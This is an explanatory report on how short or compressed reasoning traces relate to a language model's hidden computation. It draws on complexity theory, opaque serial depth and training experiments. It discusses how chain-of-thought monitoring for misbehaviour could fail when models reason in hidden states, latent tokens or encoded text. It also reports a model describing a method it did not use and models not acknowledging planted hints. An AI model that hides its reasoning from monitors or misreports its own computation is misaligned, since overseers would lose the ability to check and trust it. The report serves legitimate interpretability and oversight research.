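# What Short Reasoning Traces Show About a Language Model's Internal Computation

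## How short reasoning traces are made, and five things they might show

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since about 2022, developers have known that a model often answers a question better if it first writes out some working. The text it writes between the question and its final answer is called a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. In recent reasoning models, a trace can run to thousands of tokens. Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, so much research now aims to make them shorter.

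People also read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and 21.7% were classed as relying on the trace as a true account of the model's internal computation, either for a method or for a safety argument. Relying on a short trace in this way is riskier because it may leave out more of the computation. How much a short trace can support depends on how it came to be short and what claim it is used for.

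### How a model produces a token

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state* (also called an "activation" in many papers). Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers.

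Every layer adds two things to the hidden state that reaches it. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the update in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

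After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position (LN, below) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again from the bottom layer with the longer text as input.

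In this process, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. A result that first appears in a late layer cannot get back to an early layer unless the model writes it as a token, which then enters at the bottom. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this exception.

A school arithmetic problem shows why this matters. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. How long does she take to finish 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? The working is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. A model that answers at once has to do both multiplications and the addition in a single pass through its layers, but a model that first writes "30" and "40" has both numbers in its input when it adds them.

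The problem comes from GSM8k-Aug, a collection that Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* to compare several ways of answering. They fine-tuned (trained further) the small model Llama-3.2-1B to answer such problems immediately, and it got 30.1% right. When they fine-tuned the same model to write the steps first, which took about 25 extra tokens per problem, it got 59.4% right.

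*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes two sources of the gain. First, written results serve as external memory, and researchers have found attention heads (components of the attention step) that carry interim results forward from a model's own earlier output. Second, extra tokens give the model extra passes through all its layers, and this benefit need not depend on what the tokens mean. In one experiment in the survey, models wrote rows of dots instead of reasoning steps and still solved complex problems. In another, researchers used vocabulary projection, a technique explained below, to recover the missing steps from the deeper layers behind such placeholders. So a model may benefit from having a trace even when the words in it contribute little.

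### The routes to a short trace

For Carmen's weekend, the text between question and answer might look like any of these:

| Version | Text before the answer "70" |
|---|---|
| Long trace | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Compressed trace | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Plan written first | time per type, then add |
| Bare answer | none |

(The long trace is long only by comparison. A real reasoning model would probably restate the question and check its sums once or twice.)

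One way to get short traces is to train the model to write briefly. *CRISP* (2026) uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that is instructed to be concise and a student that is not. The student writes a solution, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. After enough rounds, the student writes briefly without the instruction. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B's traces became up to 56% shorter while its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.3%. Other developers fine-tune on short examples or use a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer traces. All of these methods produce *directly generated* short traces, which the model writes without first writing a longer version.

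The other way is to take a trace that a model has already written and delete, rewrite or summarise parts of it, which produces a *compressed* trace. This leaves the model that wrote the original unchanged. *ConMax* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to produce a shorter trace from the question and the long trace. The second model's reward is high if a frozen reasoning model (one whose weights stay fixed), given the question and the shortened trace, assigns a high probability to the correct answer. The reward is also higher for text that the frozen model might plausibly have written, to keep the compressor from producing disconnected keywords.

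Many projects mix the two routes, including ConMax, whose compressed traces are meant as training data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on original traces and another on compressed ones. Across five test sets, the copy trained on compressed traces averaged 4,906 tokens per answer with 53.5% accuracy, compared with 8,603 tokens and 54.2% for the copy trained on the originals. A small reasoning model from the company DeepSeek wrote the original traces, a second model compressed them, and Qwen2.5 was trained on the result and now generates short traces directly. Its traces may closely resemble the compressed DeepSeek traces, but the computation behind them took place in Qwen2.5.

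Two traces can match word for word but have been produced in different ways, and nobody can tell which way from the text alone. For example, if a compressor extracted the line "30 + 40 = 70" from the long trace, the model had already written both products, and they were in its input when it added them. If a retrained model wrote the line with nothing before it, the 30 and the 40 had to come from its hidden states, or perhaps it had seen so many similar problems in training that it did not multiply anything.

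Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. A directly generated short trace is therefore evidence about the trained model. It doesn't summarize how the old model worked, even if both are equally accurate. The training loss in CRISP, for instance, compares token probabilities but not the hidden states that produce them, so the student could produce the same short text through a different computation. Researchers have to examine both models to find out whether training moved the multiplications from the text into the hidden states or eliminated them.

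Prompting for brevity is an intermediate case. It leaves the weights unchanged, but the instruction changes the input and therefore the hidden states. The effect lasts only while the instruction is in the prompt.

The most extreme form of shortening removes the text entirely. Some models feed a hidden state back in as the next input in place of a written word, and this vector is called a *latent token*.

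### Four ways to look behind the text

Two of the standard tools read hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states from many problems to predict some quantity, such as the minutes Carmen spent on sudokus. If it correctly predicts 40 on a problem outside its training data, the hidden state carries that number, whether or not the model uses it. *Vocabulary projection*, or the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from any layer, as if it came from the last layer, and produces a ranked list of tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) sets out this approach. It needs no extra training, but a result that takes several tokens to write will not show up cleanly in the list.

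The other two tools are interventions. *Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding hidden state from another run, such as one where Carmen solved 9 sudokus instead of 8. If the answer moves from 70 to 75, it depended on something the replaced hidden state carried. In *replay*, the researcher leaves the hidden states alone, replaces the model's own trace with a fixed, cut or edited one, and records the answer. Barez and colleagues caution that the model might never have written the edited trace, so a changed answer may be due to the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the edited step.

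### Five claims about a trace

Researchers tend to call a trace *faithful* if it gives a true account of the computation behind the answer, but they divide that idea differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses three properties: sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Barez and colleagues use four conditions: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, nothing critical is missing, and the reasoning is sound. For short traces, it helps to separate five claims, because a text that leaves out steps can easily satisfy some of them but cannot satisfy others.

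A trace is *sufficient* if a reader who has the question and the trace can reach the answer. This is a weak claim, and how weak depends on the reader. Anyone who can multiply can get 70 from the question alone, so for that reader even an empty trace is sufficient. For a reader who can add but not multiply, "30 + 40 = 70" helps, but the plan "time per type, then add" does not. Jia and colleagues use a stricter test that leaves out the question. They give an outside model only the trace $C$ and measure its remaining uncertainty about the answer $A$, written $H(A \mid C)$. The plan fails this test for every reader because it contains no numbers. Both tests measure what a reader can get from the trace. The model that wrote it might have reached 70 differently, for example by counting each crossword as two sudokus, which makes 14 sudokus at 5 minutes each.

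A trace is *used* if changing it changes the model's answer in the matching way. Jia and colleagues call this necessity and point out that transcripts cannot establish it, since somebody has to alter the trace and see how the model responds, as replay does. Suppose a researcher edits Carmen's long trace to 5 × 8 = 45 and 30 + 45 = 75. The model used the trace if it now answers 75, but if it still answers 70, it did not use the trace, or at least did not need it, even though the original text was sufficient. Barez and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a model still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers had deleted the step 144 = 12 × 12.

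A model can also use a plan that doesn't help the reader. If a researcher replaces the plan "time per type, then add" with "count the puzzles, then multiply by 10" and the model now answers 110, the model used its plan, but our reader who cannot multiply still learns nothing from it.

The result of a step is *encoded* if it can be read from the model's hidden states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show this for Carmen's problem. They trained GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, to reason with six latent tokens and no text, then applied vocabulary projection to the vectors. In the first vector's list, 3 and 10 appear near the top, and in the next, 30 ranks first. Then 5 and 8 appear together, and after them 40 ranks first. After the model processes the sixth latent token, 70 ranks first.

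The same search over the whole test set found a complete correct sequence of steps in 93% of the problems that this model answered correctly (counting numbers from the question as available). Sequences borrowed from unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time across the models tested, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe correctly call the evidence correlational, because a hidden state might encode a 40 that the model doesn't use, with the answer coming from 14 × 5 instead. In ordinary written traces, once the model has written "40", the hidden state at that position also carries a 40 simply because it is the input there. Finding a 40 is therefore useful evidence of unwritten reasoning only if it appears before the model writes it, or in a model that never writes it. A replay experiment cannot provide this evidence, since the answer may change with every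 edit to the 40 even if no probe could find the number before the model wrote it.

A trace is a *record* if the model computed the steps that the trace states, in that order. Most people have this in mind when they read a chain of thought, and it is a much stronger claim than the earlier ones. The long trace for Carmen is not a record if the model reached the answer through 14 × 5. It is also not a record if the hidden states held 40 before 30, or held both at once, even if a probe can read both numbers clearly.

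Barez and colleagues give a real example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal features worked partly like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, but when asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Because it gave that description afterwards, the example bears on explanations in general more than on traces written before an answer. A trace can also be accurate without affecting the answer. A model might work out 30, 40 and 70 in its hidden states before it writes a word and then write the steps in the right order, in which case deleting them would not change its answer.

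Finally, a trace is *complete* if it includes everything that influenced the answer. The compressed line "30 + 40 = 70" can accurately record an addition the model performed and still be incomplete, because it omits the two multiplications that also influenced the answer. Compression will often remove such steps, even when the original trace was complete. Barez and colleagues ask only that a trace include the causally important factors, not a sentence for every internal operation, which no text could provide.

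Outside influences are harder to detect than missing sums. Suppose the question mentions that a friend of Carmen's puts the total at 75 minutes, and the model writes 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 9 = 45, 30 + 45 = 75. The friend's guess produced the answer but doesn't appear in the trace. Jia and colleagues define completeness as $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once the trace is known, the prompt $P$ adds no further information about the answer. This trace counts as complete under their definition because it fixes the answer at 75, leaving no uncertainty for the prompt to reduce (mathematically, $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never be larger than $H(A \mid C)$). The formula does detect a different failure, in which the trace still supports 70 but the model answers 75. To detect arithmetic that has been changed to fit a cue, a researcher needs a *hint test*, which involves planting a cue, checking whether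 it changes the answer, and then checking whether the cue appears in the trace.

Jia and colleagues ran such a test on difficult science questions, keeping only those where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But Qwen3-8B scored lower on one of their measures of use, because its answers shifted less than the DeepSeek model's when the researchers cut off access to the trace. They attribute this to a bias in the measure, and a second measure, based on gradients, ranked the two models as expected. They may be right, but under these definitions a model can mention more of what influenced its answer without depending more on its trace.

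*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests conflate two faults, because a trace can omit a cue and still be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer. In this report's terms, such a trace is sufficient but incomplete, and it need not be false. This matters a great deal for short traces, which leave things out by design. A complete trace, however, may have no effect on the answer. A model could settle on 70 early, then list every sum, the friend's guess and the weight it gave that guess, and keep the same answer however someone changed the list.

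## What theory says must be written down

In one pass through its layers, a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps that build on each other. On a long enough problem, it therefore cannot compute the answer before it writes the working, and the calculation has to go through the text. Much of the case for reading traces as a safety measure relies on this serial-depth argument. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from this paper the intuition that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

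### Dependent steps and written results

A step that needs an earlier result has to happen in a higher layer than the step that produced it, because information never moves down through the layers. Attention also takes results only from lower layers, so a longer text doesn't give the model more layers to work with. The model can continue past the last layer only by using what it has written.

Suppose a model can take 6 dependent steps in one pass, and a problem needs 20 steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. The first pass reaches step 6. If the model writes that result down, the second pass can start from it and reach step 12, the third reaches step 18, and the fourth finishes. In general, if a problem has $D$ dependent steps and the model can take $k$ per pass, it needs at least $\lceil D/k \rceil$ passes ($D/k$ rounded up). In this example, the model needs at least 4 passes,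 and the last one writes the answer, so it must write down at least 3 intermediate results.

Writing down those 3 results would still leave 16 of the 20 out of the text, so a trace like this can be essential to the answer and yet give a very incomplete account of the calculation.

The figure of 20 must also be the smallest number of dependent steps that any method needs, which is hard to judge from a worked solution. Adding 16 numbers one after another takes 15 dependent additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes only 4 rounds, because the additions within a round do not depend on each other. A model with enough parallel capacity might therefore do in one pass a calculation that takes a page in a textbook.

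The model has to write something from which its next pass can recover each of the 3 results, but the argument doesn't require that a person be able to read it. Any code will do, such as "blue" for 30 and "green" for 40. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a separate reason to expect words to have their ordinary meanings. Models learn to predict human text, and the usual sense of a word helps them do that. But training for correct answers gives the trace a second purpose, and they warn that much more of this training could make traces harder to interpret.

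### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists make the argument exact by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and some output the majority value of their inputs. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰, while transformers with a trace of unlimited length can simulate any computer program.

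Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what lies between those extremes:

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
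| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly what a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs assume a transformer that stores numbers with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Proving that a transformer can solve a problem involves constructing one that does, which requires three idealisations. Each attention head divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects and gives the rest nothing, no position attends to itself, and the model can apply its rescaling step to a chosen part of the hidden state. The proofs of what a transformer cannot solve don't need these idealisations. The claim that a transformer can solve more with $n$ reasoning tokens than with none also depends on unproved conjectures about circuits that most complexity theorists believe.

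Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume instead that every number has a fixed count of bits and that the model rounds after each operation, which is closer to how real models run. Without a trace, such a transformer cannot get beyond AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates, so it cannot tell whether a very long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With $T$ written tokens, it can carry out any circuit of $T$ gates. Their construction uses one token per gate. Attention fetches the gate's inputs, the feed-forward step computes its output, and the model writes that output as a token, which becomes input to the first layer. The result allows different weights for each input length, and it shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

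Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. In one, the input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the model must say where the objects end up after all of them. The order matters, and under the usual conjectures no fixed-depth circuit can solve the problem for lists of every length. Models solved it when they wrote down the arrangement after each step, but when they didn't, they mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. By contrast, a model can add numbers modulo 7 by counting everything in parallel, and shallow models did well on that task for lists of reasonable length without writing anything down.

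The second row of the table poses the biggest problem for short traces. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem on which a trace of logarithmic length would help, and Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model with such a trace stays in AC⁰. A trace of ten tokens, each 0 or 1, has only 1,024 possible versions, so a wide enough circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written.

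The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and on that scale any fixed number of passes counts as fixed depth. They imply that no fixed length of trace will be enough for every size of a truly serial problem. This is consistent with the 20-step example, where 3 tokens determined whether the model could solve the problem, because for a given model and problem, going from one pass to four quadruples the available depth.

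Those results concern what some transformer could do. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove limits for any particular transformer, however its developers trained it. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit $C$ can reach on it, where $y(x)$ is the correct answer to input $x$:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sup_C \Pr[C(x) = y(x)]$$

A model's accuracy cannot stay above the ceiling if someone replaces its trace with text that does not depend on what the trace contained. So a model that scores above the ceiling does so because of what its trace contains, which is most of what it means for a trace to be used. A second theorem shows that the question and the finished trace are sufficient for a reader capable of only one pass to get the answer, because the model itself produces its answer in one pass after the trace ends. He and colleagues point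 out that neither theorem requires the trace to be a true record or even legible.

They tested this on the same kind of rearrangement problem with four-layer transformers. Models trained with a trace solved lists of every length from 8 to 128, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the trace. He and colleagues then trained models to write only $T$ steps for a list of $n$ rearrangements, and the models solved the task only when $T = n$. For some problems, therefore, a useful trace has a minimum length, and training a model to write a shorter one makes it less accurate.

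### What filler tokens can add

Rows of dots helped the models in Pan and colleagues' survey, but Li and colleagues cite an early experiment in which dots were no better than answering immediately. The depth argument is consistent with both results. The extra pass at each dot can attend to the question and do some computation. But the input dot is the same whatever the previous pass computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer, and the 20-step calculation would remain stuck at step 6 however many dots were added.

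Filler therefore adds parallel work. To check whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100, a model could test a few pairs at each dot and collect the findings at the end, since no pair depends on another. (If the model chooses how many dots to write, it could also store a result in the number of dots, but then the dots are no longer meaningless.)

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) compares filler with real reasoning in a model that issues commands to a small file system. Some files are locked, and occasionally a message announces that a lock has changed, without giving its new state. The model has to work out the current locks from the history and leave locked files alone. When Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning before each command, between 1.4% and 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it had to answer directly, 22.8% did. Replacing its reasoning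 with dots of the same length did not reproduce the benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a history that differed in one lock, the model acted on the inserted reasoning, so it was using the content of the text.

The agent probably depended on its trace for a calculation that it had enough depth to do without one. An episode contains only three of these announced changes, and keeping track of three changes should not need more layers than an 8-billion-parameter model has. An accurate table of every file's lock did not reproduce the benefit of the model's own working either, even though a human reader would find the table brief, correct and sufficient.

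### How deep a real model is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the argument into a number developers can calculate. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest calculation it can do between two points that people can interpret, which in an ordinary transformer means between one token and the next. They measure depth in elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count a sum of $n$ numbers as $\log_2 n$ operations deep because of the pairing trick above. Finding the shallowest circuit that does the same job as a network is intractable, so they calculate an upper bound from the network's own structure. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the smallest is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text, so doubling the length adds only 8 to the bound.

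These figures are not counts of reasoning steps. One step that a person would recognise, such as 5 × 8 = 40, might take many layers, and nobody has a general way to convert between the two. The bound is also a weak guarantee. It shows only that the smallest model must use its text for a calculation that needs more than 4,490 elementary operations in sequence, and problems that people would call hard may well need fewer.

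The number is more useful for comparing designs. In a standard transformer, depth grows with the number of layers and hardly at all with the length of the text. If a model carries a hidden state forward from each token to the next, as recurrent networks do, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the model can do a long calculation without writing it down. Feeding latent tokens back into a model has a similar effect if nobody can interpret them.

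Someone still has to decide which points count as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. Roughly, a token counts if the model first learned its meaning from human-readable data, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or made the tokens stand for something else, such as encoded hidden states. By this rule, depth in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. But the rule deliberately ignores ordinary later training, so a strong length penalty could make a model's trace unreadable without changing its measured depth.

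Some developers have started to add depth in other ways. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once per token. In the illustrative example, running the layers twice would allow 12 steps per pass, so the 20-step problem would need only 1 written result instead of 3. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies going further. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

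### What models can do without a trace

Depth sets an upper limit on how much a model can compute without writing anything down, but how much of that capacity it uses has to be measured. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tested how well models reason when they write nothing before the answer. This ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which means better text prediction after the first stage of training. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their traces contain. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and that current systems increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. OpenAI calls reasoning without a trace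 an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, but it expects monitoring through traces to get harder as models scale.

Smaller open models still lose a great deal of accuracy without their traces. He and colleagues erased the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on AIME, a mathematics competition, and accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the theorem does not predict how large the drop should be. Part of the drop occurred because the models were evidently reading the answer off the finished trace. Shuffling the trace's sentences did no harm, and when the researchers kept only the beginning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The drop shows that the models needed some working, but not how much, and a far shorter trace might have served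 as well.

Better performance without a trace narrows the range of problems to which the depth argument applies, but does not refute it. The 6 steps per pass in the example can increase without adding layers, because a model can learn to use its layers more efficiently, find parallel methods, or remember results that an older model had to calculate. At 10 steps per pass, the model needs only 1 written result for the 20-step problem, and at 20 it needs none. Slow growth in measured depth is therefore only partly reassuring, and Sheffield and colleagues present the measure as a complement to tests without a trace.

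A short trace is therefore hard to interpret on its own. If a strong model writes three lines before solving a problem that it can also solve with no trace, the depth argument is no reason to think those lines helped. If its accuracy drops sharply without them, they probably did help, at least on that kind of problem. The test has to use the same model, because a newer model may not need the written steps that an older one needed. The need to save computing power also favours short traces. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, and is easier to monitor, but takes more computing power to run.

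### How much a compressed trace can reveal

Compressed traces face another limit, which comes from information theory. Let $M$ be the mechanism an investigator is unsure of, $Q$ the question, $T$ the original trace, and $C$ a compression of it made without access to the model. The mutual information $I(M;T \mid Q)$ is the number of bits by which reading $T$ reduces the uncertainty about $M$, on average, for someone who already has the question. (Some developers also use mutual information as a training objective for short traces.) The compressor has only $Q$ and $T$ to work with, so anything that $C$ reveals about this model's mechanism must have come through $T$:

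$$I(M;C \mid Q) \le I(M;T \mid Q)$$

Take Carmen's puzzles again. Suppose that the model either adds the two products or takes the 14 × 5 shortcut, and that the two mechanisms are equally likely. The investigator starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that the trace names the correct mechanism 80% of the time, whichever it is. The uncertainty left after reading it is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.722 \text{ bits},$$

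so the trace provides about 0.278 bits. A trace that is right four times out of five removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty. Now let a compressor drop the naming half the time, at random. Half the time the investigator learns as much as before, and the other half nothing, which leaves 0.139 bits on average.

This calculation works only if the compressor drops text at random. If it always cut "14 × 5" and always kept the two products, an investigator who knew this could infer 14 × 5 from a missing method and still get the full 0.278 bits. In either case, compression cannot add information. It can still help in practice, because the bound assumes a reader who extracts everything the text contains, and few people can do that with a trace of 10,000 tokens.

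When the same model writes the summary, the bound no longer holds. The model's weights and hidden states can influence the summary directly, without going through the trace. If $S$ stands for everything the summariser has from the model beyond the trace, the limit becomes

$$I(M;C \mid Q) \le I(M;T \mid Q) + I(M;S \mid Q,T)$$

In Carmen's case, the second term could be as large as the 0.722 bits that the trace left unresolved. The model might write "30 + 40 = 70" in its trace and then mention 14 × 5 in its summary, and the summary might be right. A separate compressor can also violate the condition if its developers trained it on feedback from the model under investigation. The first inequality doesn't apply to a short trace that the model generated directly, because that trace wasn't compressed from a longer one.

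The larger limit allows a gain but does not guarantee one. A model can also produce a plausible account of a method it did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the one. Such a summary adds detail and confidence but no information about the mechanism, and readers cannot tell this from the wording. An investigator can test a model's summary by giving the same trace to an outside summariser and checking which summary better predicts the result of an intervention. If the model did compute 14 × 5, for instance, patching in a 15 where its hidden states carry the 14 should change the answer to 75. If the model's summary predicts such results no better than the outsider's, there is no reason to credit the model with inside knowledge.

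## Training experiments in which the correct trace is known

No program can reliably check the traces of a large reasoning model, because they are long, loosely worded and often ambiguous. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial problems, using a generator that produces each problem together with its correct trace. A program can then check the model's trace line by line, so the researchers can score the trace and the answer separately. They can also choose which traces the model learns from, including deliberately wrong ones.

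A trace that passes every check is *valid*. Validity is not one of the five claims, but it is close to sufficiency, because a reader who follows a valid trace will nearly always reach the answer. Knowing that a trace is valid does little to establish whether it is a record. If a model multiplies the wrong two numbers and writes down exactly what it did, its trace is an accurate record but is invalid. Carmen's long trace is valid, but it is not a record if the model took the 14 × 5 shortcut.

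### Grade-school problems with checkable working

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that Ye and colleagues built to study how models reason. One of its problems is roughly this: Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

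All arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12. The correct trace has 18 ilea, 21 manatees and 21 glands, then 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and finally 21 × 16 = 14. It leaves out the walruses. The checker tests the arithmetic and whether each line uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes. If a model adds the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees instead of to the 21 glands, the trace fails even though the sum is right.

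The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on new problems of up to 23 operations. The models differed only in the traces that accompanied the training problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero makes every product that depends on it zero.

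| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Correct, with every quantity computed | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
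| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model in the first row was trained only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checker could not parse 352 of these traces, and another 14 broke a different formal rule, such as using a name before defining it. The remaining 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In almost all of those, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was still correct, usually because the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one (234 cases) or because the model later multiplied the error by zero (119 cases).

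This helps explain the 31.6%. Many of these traces contain an error that could not have changed the answer, so a model that calculated strictly from its own written lines would still have got those problems right. The full counts are consistent with this explanation. On hard problems, valid traces do not always lead to correct answers, nor invalid ones to wrong answers, but validity and correctness remain closely linked. At 23 operations, the model answered correctly after 94% of its valid traces but only 32% of its invalid ones.

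The exact figure also depends on the training run. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations had both a correct answer and a valid trace, compared with 39.7% in this replication. At most 23.2% of their model's correct answers could therefore have had invalid traces. Doubling the length of training in the replication did not close the gap, and about 29% of its correct answers still had invalid traces.

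Puduppully and colleagues write that an invalid trace "does not show that no useful reasoning occurred internally", and they did not test whether any trace faithfully records the computation.

### Training on the wrong traces

To train the swapped model, the researchers paired each problem with a trace from an unrelated one. The model learned to write unrelated traces itself. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It never produced a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range.

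This result is weaker evidence than it seems that a trace's meaning doesn't matter, because a model trained with no trace did better, at 87.6% (last row of the table). Short problems dominate the average, and both models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. At 11 operations the swapped model's accuracy was down to 30%, and beyond the training range it did about as well as always answering 0. So it was working out the shorter problems in its hidden states, and the irrelevant text, if anything, got in the way. Reading the trace would not reveal how the model reached the answer 11, because the model wrote down none of the relevant intermediate computation.

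The shuffled traces are more informative. The researchers scrambled the tokens of the first sentences in each trace into a single unreadable block and left the later sentences intact. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model matched the one trained on clean traces, even on the hardest problems. With 30% scrambled, it still scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations, three times as much as the model without a trace, even though none of these traces passed the checker.

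The model still used values from the scrambled blocks. In one example, two of the readable lines after the block used the values 13 and 22 from it, and both were correct. In another, the model took a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, and the error led to a wrong final answer. One would expect this if the model uses the block as storage. The later steps depend on the block's contents, even though it doesn't explain the reasoning to a human reader. Accuracy fell sharply as the scrambled share grew.

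### Does a short trace show that the model planned it?

The model trained on clean traces almost never computed a quantity that was not needed to answer the question. Ye and colleagues had taken this as evidence that such models determine in advance which steps are necessary. If they are right, a short trace with only the necessary steps would be evidence of unwritten planning.

Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. Only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Minimality therefore depends heavily on the training examples. (The model with the padded traces did worse at 15 operations but about ten points better at 23. Two runs of the clean model differed by as much, so this is only a hint that the extra steps help.)

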